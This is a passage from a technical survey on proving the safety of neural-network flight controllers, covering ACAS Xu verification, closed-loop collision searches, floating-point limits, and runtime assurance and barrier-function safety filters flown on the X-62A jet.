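Julian and colleagues first trained one network to reproduce the table's scores. It took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size, but ran 50 times slower. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories, which together ran slightly faster than the table. Small errors in the scores can swap the best advisory with the second best, so they penalised errors that could cause this swap more heavily. In the single network, this raised the share of turn advisories that matched the table's from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent.

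The final 45 networks had a simulated near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table, so by this measure compression did not reduce safety. But these averages don't show where the errors are. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the prototype networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the table's advisory is clear of conflict, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it is a turn. The tables Boniol and colleagues used have nearly four times as many grid points as the 2018 table, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between versions.

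### Proving facts about one decision

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of these networks, each of which has 300 ReLU neurons. If we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can determine whether any input produces a given output. But 300 neurons have 2^300 on-off combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then correcting these inconsistencies during the search.

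Suppose the solver must determine whether a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can output 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. The solver starts with every variable at zero. It raises the network's output to 0.5, which requires one of the neurons, say the first, to output 0.5. That neuron's input is still zero, so the solver raises that input to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second neuron now has an input of −0.5 and an output of zero, as the ReLU requires, so the solver has found an answer without trying any on-off combinations.

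Proving that no answer exists usually requires splitting on whether some of the neurons are on or off. Suppose x is between −0.4 and 0.4 instead. If the first neuron is on, x is positive, the second neuron is off, and the output is at most 0.4. If the first neuron is off, x is negative or zero, and the output is −x, which is also at most 0.4. The output therefore never reaches 0.5, and one split was enough to settle both neurons. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times, and in the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others.

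Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The last column of the table gives Boniol and colleagues' results for the lookup tables. For properties 5 to 10, those results are for the lookup table with the same previous advisory as the network.

| Property | Prototype networks | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores within a set limit | Proved for 41 of 45, 4 timed out | Fails on 3 of 5 |
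| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 of 36, false for 35 | Fails on 3 of 5 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | Proved for all 42 tested | Holds |
| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, flying away: never "clear" | Proved for all 42 tested | Holds |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 | Holds |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | Proved for 1 | Holds |
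| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out | Holds |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | False | Holds |
| 9. Intruder near, after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 | Holds |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear" | Proved for 1 | Holds |

Checking property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing. Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour repeating the previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real error, and they planned to retrain the network.

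Boniol and colleagues point out that some properties proved for networks are false for the tables that the networks imitate, and ask which should count as the truth. The conflict is narrower than this suggests, because Properties 5 and 7 fail only on tables for previous advisories that the original properties did not cover. Boniol and colleagues must also have tested modified versions of Properties 1 and 2, because the originals concern scores, which their compressed tables don't store.

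Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time in the worst case. A suspected counterexample is easy to check by running the network, so the problem is in NP. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, they turned a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then "not c" is 1 − c, and a clause with terms p, q and r becomes

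1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up n clauses can output n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for checking networks would also solve the puzzle fast.

The network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the proof must also force them to be 0 or 1. One way is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which happens only at those two values. The original proof used a different test, which x = 0.5 also passes. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that Sälzer and Lange later fixed some problems in the proof.

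### Right decisions that end in a collision

A proof about one decision doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying almost straight at the drone, with both aircraft flying at least 960 feet per second. The networks never output "clear of conflict" in this situation. But the aircraft meet in less than a second, and in that time the strongest turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision occurs even though the property holds. Safety depends on all the earlier decisions and on how the aircraft responded to them.

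Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole control loop was safe under assumptions that favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The drone also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors, and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least work under these.

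Their search uses a version of the system in which software rounds the positions, heading and speeds to a grid before the network runs. The grid steps are at first 500 feet, 1.5 degrees and 100 feet per second. This limits the number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its neurons.

The search starts at the collision and works backwards. Bak and Tran divided all the possible collision states into 1,267,200 boxes, the product of 4 divisions for relative position, 11 for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the last advisory, and 2 for whether the aircraft had been level or converging vertically.

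In each box, the last advisory determines how the drone turned during the final second, so the program can run the motion backwards exactly to find the set of states one second earlier. It then checks where in this set the network would have issued that advisory. The network's output also depends on the previous advisory, so the program tries all five. It discards the states where the network would have issued a different advisory, and goes back another second from those that remain.

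If no states remain, that box is safe. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the system's range, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. That path may exist only because of the rounding, so the program replays it with the original networks. If the aircraft miss each other, the program halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either proves a rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one.

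### What the search found

It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the same collision also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the system commanded a turn as soon as the fast intruder came into range, but the slow drone could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might prevent this collision.

In another, more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path. The system turned the drone back into that path and caused a collision that would not have happened otherwise. Designers often judge collision avoidance systems by how much they reduce the total number of near-collisions, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some new ones.

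In a third case, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second and the encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

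Many of the collisions involved a slow drone, so the next search limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, it checked 3.7 million boxes in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original system did have a collision with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

The successful proof has three limits. First, it applies to the rounded system, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to keep the rounding in the flight software, and the network would again behave like a large table. Second, it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis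 to continuous time. Third, almost all of the speeds it covers are unrealistically high. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standards for these systems limit ground speed to 600 knots, or 1,013 feet per second, which is near the bottom of the proven range.

### How much simulation would have shown

Bak and Tran also tested the system with random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million, the number used to evaluate the original compression. They ran 100 batches of level encounters and 100 of encounters in which the aircraft converge vertically. The level batches averaged 17 collisions each. The vertically converging batches averaged 0.07, so most of those batches had none.

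The simulated collisions were also all of one type, with a fast intruder and a slow drone. In the level encounters that ended in collision, the intruder averaged 998 feet per second and the drone 133. Across 150 million level simulations, no drone that collided was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a level collision with the drone flying at 882. An engineer who had only the simulations might have concluded that a minimum drone speed of 500 feet per second would prevent these collisions.

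But simulation can include conditions that the proof leaves out. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million random level encounters for each of several intruder behaviours. When the intruder flew straight, 0.0008 per cent of encounters ended in a collision. When it turned steadily, between 0.04 and 0.06 per cent did, at least 50 times as many. They judged that fully verifying the original system, even with a straight-flying intruder, was probably beyond the tools of the time.

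Most other closed-loop methods work forwards. They start from a set of states, compute a set that contains every state the system could reach next and possibly some it could not, and repeat. If the computed sets include no collision, the system is safe. If they do include one, it may be a state the system cannot actually reach, so forward methods are poor at finding real failures. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) applied this approach to the ACAS Xu networks, and *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop acas xu properties* (Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used it on selected encounters.

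*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), by Julian and Kochenderfer, used forward analysis to prove the safety of two simpler, open-source imitations, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. According to Bak and Tran, the HorizontalCAS analysis took 227 processor-hours even with both aircraft's speeds fixed. Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds in a minute on a 128-processor server. However, their proof used rounding and left out sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, all of which Julian and Kochenderfer's method can allow for.

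### Proofs about numbers that computers don't use

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers. But the aircraft's computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In double precision, with rounding downwards, working from left to right gives 0 because the first addition loses the 1, while subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up long lists of products, and different processors may add them in different orders. The paper therefore argues that proofs about the full-precision network are about the wrong network, because nobody deploys it.

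Rounding can break even simple mathematical properties. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as its input rises, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Tools that check the program code itself can model the rounding, but they don't scale well to large networks.

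Reluplex also computes with floating-point numbers, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and resets its equations if the error is too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this risk exists in practice. They systematically searched for and found inputs that broke properties a verifier had reported as proved, and they built networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results.

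For ACAS Xu, rounding matters most where two advisories have nearly equal scores, because a tiny error can change the advisory from a left turn to a right turn. A proof can allow for this by requiring the best score to beat the next best by more than the largest possible rounding error. Bak and Tran's method avoids much of the problem because it runs the network instead of analysing it, but the aircraft's computer must then produce the same outputs as the computer used for the check.

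### What no verifier can decide

Checking one decision of a ReLU network may be slow, but it always ends with an answer. For the closed loop, however, Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can determine for every ReLU network and plant whether the system will ever reach a bad state. This holds even when the plant only feeds the network's output back as its next input.

The reason is that such a loop can run any computer program. Schilling and Zimmermann use a simple computer that has only two counters and a list of instructions but can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The network receives the current line number and the two counters and outputs their next values. ReLU neurons are well suited to this. For example, ReLU(c − 1) subtracts one from a counter and stops at zero. Each pass through the loop executes one instruction, and the "bad state" is the program's last line.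 A general verifier could therefore tell whether any program will finish, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

For a class of simpler plants, including some models of cruise control, the problem is semi-decidable. A search will eventually find a bad state if one is reachable, but it may run forever if the system is safe. This result depends on unlimited time and unlimited numbers. An encounter between two aircraft lasts a few minutes, so a verifier can stop after a fixed number of steps. Smooth activation functions raise a separate difficulty because their formulas contain exponentials. *Verisig* (2018) showed that it is decidable which outputs a single network can reach if the network has one hidden layer. The same holds for more layers if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

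### Closed loops and exact tables in 2026

Forward methods still work mostly on small problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which four tools attempted the same 12 closed-loop benchmarks as the year before. One benchmark, VerticalCAS, has nine networks of 100 hidden neurons each. The starting sets are often narrow and the time spans short. In the cruise-control benchmark, the two cars' starting speeds are known to within 0.2 units, and the proof has to cover five seconds. One tool, immrax, treats every controller as if it acted continuously instead of at intervals, so its proofs apply to a slightly different loop.

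Two groups have instead tried to reproduce the table exactly. Christensen and colleagues combine a network with a small table of its mistakes. They run the network on every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever it is wrong. In flight, the system checks this list before using the network, so each extra mistake only makes the list longer. In their best designs for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the networks were right on at least 97 per cent of the points, and the combination was right on all of them. This guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas an earlier version of the method checked whole regions between them. The full ACAS X systems also have up to 10,000 times as many states as HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS.

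Boniol and colleagues compress the tables without a neural network. They turn each table into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the input, with identical parts merged. Many parts can be merged because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. Each table shrinks from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and all five fit into about 12 megabytes, well below the limit that led engineers to try networks. The generated program has about 1.5 million lines, too many to review by hand, but they compared its output with every entry in the tables.

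Both methods preserve the table's decisions, including any that would cause a collision. The diagrams also omit the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to weigh several intruders against each other, so for now the diagrams can replace the tables only in encounters with a single intruder.

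## Fighter jet: overriding an unproven pilot in flight

A network that flies a fighter jet is much harder to verify than one that picks among five turn advisories. When the US Air Force wanted to fly such networks, it left them unproven and relied on runtime assurance, which monitors an unproven controller during operation and overrides it before the system leaves a safe region. Any proof then has to cover only the monitor and whatever takes over.

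The aircraft is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to test flight control systems. Learned policies, which the Air Force calls AI agents, first flew it in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights in 16 days. Some agents fought simulated aircraft beyond visual range, and others fought them at close range, which is called dogfighting. The agents chose the manoeuvres, and the jet's existing control layers determined how to move the control surfaces. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the dogfighting programme, reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

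In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A in a dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from meeting. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights.

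*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things these tests lacked. The Air Force added a real sensor in April 2026, when an agent used live data from an infrared pod to intercept a T-38 training jet. The agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The Aviationist (2026) describes tests of a missile-evasion agent on the same fighter jet, again with pilots aboard who could disengage it.

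### Two hundred limits and a safety pilot

The X-62A's main protection is a set of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to get worse for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve. The Air Current reports that the system was proven in the late 1990s and that the Air Force left it unchanged when it upgraded the jet for machine learning in 2022.

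Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated all these flights "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The rating did not depend on how well the agents flew. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the test system confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle. This leaves the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft if an experiment goes wrong.

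The trips stayed the same when the agents changed, so engineers could swap agents in minutes and fly a corrected one within hours. An official quoted by AFRL said the trips made this possible without new airworthiness problems. Nobody needed to trace the network's weights to requirements, because the requirements applied to the trips.

This evidence is incomplete because Kohler's statement about the dogfights covers only the pilots' own switch and gives no count of automatic trips. The arrangement also needs a pilot on board. In an uncrewed combat aircraft, software would have to fly the recovery too.

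### Overriding while the backup can still recover

Control engineers have a standard design for this, the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term to 1998 work by Seto and others, and credit Sha with bringing it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "simplicity to control complexity". In this design, an unproven controller normally runs the plant. A backup controller is simpler and usually performs worse, but its behavior has been proven. A decision module chooses which of the two to connect.

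The decision module must switch to the backup before the plant breaks a limit, because switching afterwards may be too late for the backup to help. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from there, would keep the plant within its limits from then on. If the module checks the state at regular intervals, it should let the unproven controller continue after each check only if every state the plant could reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise the backup should take over at once.

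This rule is enough to keep the plant safe. If the state is recoverable now and the module lets the unproven controller continue, the state will still be recoverable at the next check. If the module switches, the backup starts from a recoverable state, so the plant stays within its limits. A plant that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one. This holds even if the unproven controller picks its commands at random, as long as the actuators limit how far the plant can move between checks.

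The pendulum with the shelf at 60 degrees shows how a designer might find the recoverable states. Any neural network can drive the rod, with the analytic controller u = −2 sin θ − ω as the backup. A decision module can use V, the Lyapunov function that proved this controller safe, to determine when to override the network. Every rod that starts with V below 0.5 misses the shelf under the backup, so the module can leave the network in control as long as V cannot reach 0.5 before the next check.

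*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the quality of a Simplex system depends on how accurately the designer estimates this region. If the estimate is too large, the system is unsafe. If it is too small, as Lyapunov estimates usually are, the module overrides the learned policy too early, and the system loses the performance that justified using the policy.

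### A backup that has saved pilots

The best-known fielded example of such an override, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. It uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict when a fighter is about to hit the ground, then takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot has lost consciousness under high acceleration.

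Suppose a jet in a shallow dive is losing 300 feet of height per second. In a 5 g recovery, 1 g balances gravity and the other 4 g slows the descent at about 129 feet per second squared. Stopping the descent then takes 300² / (2 × 129), or about 350 feet. If the jet needs half a second to roll level and respond, it loses another 150 feet. The system therefore has to start the recovery at least roughly 500 feet above the ground.

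Each number in this calculation can be wrong. If the jet pulls only 4 g, it needs about 615 feet and hits the ground. If the recovery begins half a second late, it needs 650 feet. If the map shows a hilltop 50 feet too low, the jet needs 550 feet above the mapped hilltop. A larger margin would protect against these errors, but it would also interrupt pilots who fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

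An undated Lockheed Martin page credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from ground collisions. In two of the saves, both in 2020, the pilots had blacked out. According to Popular Science, the system engaged at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it. These counts are much stronger evidence than a simulation, but they do not include cases in which the system failed to save an aircraft.

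Its use is still spreading. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was about to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

An abrupt override suits an unconscious pilot better than an agent that has to fly close to its limits for minutes at a time. A safety filter alters the proposed command only as much as it needs to. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, which extends the barrier functions from the pendulum example to a system whose commands are still open. Write h for a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, the actuators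 can produce some command for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. So h may fall, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If α(h) is 0.1h, for example, h can shrink by no more than a tenth of its current value per second, and it never reaches zero.

In a hypothetical jet, the pilot sets the vertical speed directly, and h is the height above a minimum altitude, the floor. With the same α, the filter allows a descent of up to 100 feet per second at 1,000 feet above the floor, but only 10 feet per second at 100 feet. It passes on gentler commands unchanged and replaces steeper ones with the nearest command that satisfies the inequality. With several limits, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every time step. Hobbs and colleagues planned a filter of this kind for a neural network.

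Real pilots can't set vertical speed directly. Pulling the stick changes the load factor, which is the acceleration the pilot feels, measured in multiples of g. This bends the flight path, which changes the vertical speed. A jet that is 100 feet above the floor and descending at 300 feet per second will break through the floor whatever the pilot does, so height alone is not a valid control barrier function for a real aircraft. A valid one has to account for speed, direction and the limits on load factor. Writing one down is hard for a plant with many state variables.

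### A safe set computed by simulation

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid writing one down. Their system, Guardrails, simulates the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight. The designer supplies only a small "backup safe set", which lies within all the limits and which the aircraft never leaves under the backup controller. From the aircraft's current state x, the program simulates the backup for the next T seconds. The state is safe if the simulated path stays within the limits throughout and ends in the backup safe set. As a formula,

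h_I(x) = min{ lowest value of h along the path, value of h_b at its end }

where h measures the distance from the limits and h_b is positive inside the backup safe set. The states for which h_I is at least zero form the "implicit safe set". Nobody has to describe its shape, because the program only ever tests the state the aircraft is in.

For the pendulum, the region V < 0.5 can serve as the backup safe set. It covers pushes from upright up to a speed of 1. In simulation, the backup stops the rod short of the shelf after any push up to a speed of about 1.86, and the rod then settles into V < 0.5. The implicit safe set includes all of those states, so a decision module that used it could leave the network in control for much longer.

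The backup controller keeps the system inside the implicit safe set. After one second of the manoeuvre, the rest of the path is the same path that the program has already checked, and at the end the system enters a set that it never leaves. The remaining task is to combine the backup's commands with the pilot's. Guardrails blends them:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup,  λ = e^(−β h_I)

where β is a positive number that the designer tunes. Deep inside the safe set, λ is close to zero and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. At the edge, λ is one and the backup has full control, so the aircraft cannot cross the edge. In between, each contributes a share. If λ is 0.75, the pilot asks for 0.2 g to push the nose down and the backup asks for 1.4 g, the command is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.1 g.

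A conventional filter would also need the slope of h_I, which means calculating how small changes in the current state would alter the whole simulated manoeuvre. This takes too much computing for an aircraft. Blending needs only the value of h_I, so designers can combine limits by taking whichever is closest to being broken, even though the resulting function has corners.

Guardrails models the jet with eight state variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor. The model treats the jet as a point that flies exactly where its nose is pointing, and it ignores wind. Airspeed is not a state variable, because the system does not control it. The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area. At 700 feet per second and a 60-degree bank, the turn has a radius of about 8,800 feet, so a jet flying straight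 at a boundary has to begin turning more than a mile and a half away.

### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The team flew Guardrails on the X-62A five times between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break the limits. The team completed 14 "test points", and the paper describes the main ones. A geofence is an invisible boundary around the permitted airspace.

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
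|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Load factor slightly exceeded the limits |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Both limits held, with mild bouncing near the floor |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll into it | Limit held, and the jet flew along the fence |
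| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once in a shallow dive | Both held until the pilot took over and ended the test |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Geofence and floor held, load factor slightly exceeded its limit |

The combined tests are the most demanding because the limits interact. In one, the jet banked to 75 degrees along the fence. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, so the 4 g limit left almost no capacity to climb away from the floor. The pilot first tried to roll into the fence, then turned away and got full control back. About half a minute later, the pilot turned hard towards the fence again with the nose down. Guardrails kept the jet out of the forbidden airspace and let the pilot pull up from the floor, but limited the pull-up command to 4 g.

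Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, and to their knowledge this was the first flight of a controller based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. However, every flight test had a human at the controls instead of a learned agent. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), placed a barrier-function filter around a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

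The proof holds for any reasonable stream of commands, so in theory it still applies when a network replaces a human pilot. But a network can change its commands faster than a human can, which could excite motions that the simplified model leaves out. The closest published flight test is HAVE HOLIDAYS, in April 2026. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says that the test included an outside developer's autonomous agent and tried improved rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, but gives no results for those rules.

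### What the proof did not cover

The load factor overshoots came from the part of the design with the simplest proof. The model assumes that the load factor N follows the command u with a simple lag:

dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

where τ is a time constant. If u never exceeds 4, then N cannot rise above 4 either, because dN/dt is zero or negative once N gets there. Guardrails therefore just capped the command at 4 g. The real jet's response is more complicated, and the measured load factor went over the limit by fractions of a g. A slightly springy response would be enough to cause this. One with a damping ratio of 0.7, a common target in control design, overshoots a step from 1 g to 4 g by about 0.14 g. Singletary and colleagues say that a lower cap or a more detailed actuator model would fix the problem.

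This is a small case of an analytic guarantee failing because the model was wrong, with no learned component involved. It did no harm because a fighter tolerates far more than 4 g. A designer using the same method for a limit that cannot be exceeded safely, such as the ground, would need to add a margin for model error.

The bouncing near the altitude floor had a different cause. As the pilot pushed the jet down, λ rose and the backup pushed the jet back up. This moved the jet away from the edge of the safe set, so λ fell and the pilot's command regained influence. A steeper blending function or a more forceful backup would have reduced the bouncing, but it would also have taken more control away from the pilot, and the team gave priority to leaving the pilot some control. The guardrails also began to intervene well before the jet reached the floor. Singletary and colleagues suggest that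 better tuning would help.

Jäger and colleagues warn that, to stay provably safe, a blended controller may have to bring in its backup earlier than necessary. They add that conflicting commands can cancel out. If the pilot rolls left and the backup rolls right at the same rate, an equal blend leaves the wings where they are, and a jet heading for the fence keeps heading for it until λ grows. The guarantee still holds because λ reaches one at the edge, but the system has less room left to manoeuvre. In filters that optimise each command, a limit can instead switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set and wear out the actuators.

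The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model inside Guardrails does not include changes in airspeed, so the proof does not cover flying too slowly. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

### Sensors, timing and layers

The Guardrails limits cover only the jet's own position, altitude and load factor, which its instruments measure well. Avoiding another aircraft would require knowing where that aircraft is, and Singletary and colleagues leave this to future work. Auto GCAS already depends on outside data. AFRL says it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so it cannot avoid an obstacle missing from the database.

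Timing is a particular concern with neural networks. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the hardware and software that run networks are designed for good average speed, and that individual responses can arrive late. They put the network in one isolated part of a computer and the monitor, backup and sensor handling in another, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side cannot disable the protection. If the network misses a deadline, the monitor switches to the backup. They tested the design on a rotating pendulum and a small rover.

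The safety argument for Simplex holds only if the monitor finishes every check on time, so the designer has to plan for the worst case. On the robot that Jäger and colleagues tested, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, almost 150 times as long. Even that was less than a tenth of the robot's control period.

Hobbs and colleagues looked for such weaknesses before anyone had built the system. They studied a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader, while a filter prevents collisions and enforces a geofence. They argue that ordinary testing could need hundreds of billions of hours to show that an autonomous controller is safe. Instead, they used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the interactions between components as well as in component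 failures.

The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, from the ground station down to the actuators. For each command in the diagram, the analyst then asks whether it could cause harm if it were given, were missing, came too early or too late, lasted too long, or stopped too soon. An evasive turn, for example, could come too late to prevent a collision, or could end while the other aircraft is still close. For each harmful case, the analyst identifies scenarios that could cause it and derives a safety requirement from each scenario.

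On the planned aircraft, the filter corrects the network, the safety trips switch off both if the aircraft leaves its permitted range, and the safety pilot can intervene at any time. These layers help most when they fail independently. If the network and the filter both use the same wrong position for the leader, the filter will not correct the network's mistake. The trips might not activate either, because a wingman can fly into its leader without exceeding any speed or acceleration limit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore also assume clear weather, daylight, no nearby traffic and a leader that flies a planned route, and they rely on the pilot to watch for a collision.

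### A standard for the components

The industry standard F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out what a system like this must contain. It was first published in 2017 and written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It calls the unproven part the "complex function" and requires four components around it, all backed by conventional evidence of safety. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor decides when to intervene, a recovery function acts as the backup, and a switch connects one source of commands at a time.

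The standard distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from a threshold inside them that triggers recovery. In the dive example, the ground is the bound and 500 feet is the threshold. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and make sure that switching does not itself cause a dangerous jolt. If the aircraft crosses the bound, the runtime assurance system has failed, whatever the complex function was doing.

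Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, explain that the four components need the same level of assurance as the function they protect against. If a failure of the complex function would be catastrophic, the monitor and backup have to meet the most demanding software requirements. This restores traceability, but only for the components around the network. In exchange, developers may be able to update the network after certification with much less rework. ASTM also recommends, but does not require, that developers avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

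The standard also makes designers calculate where the protection works. They list the operating conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The protected region is the overlap:

coverage = (conditions covered by any monitor) ∩ (conditions covered by any recovery function)

Outside this overlap, designers must not use the system. The coverage includes only dangers that a monitor can detect and a manoeuvre can avoid. The standard's example is Auto GCAS, in which the complex function is the human pilot, who has a licence but can still black out. Auto GCAS covers collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft, for which Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system, Auto ACAS.

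## Water tank: a shield computed from a specification

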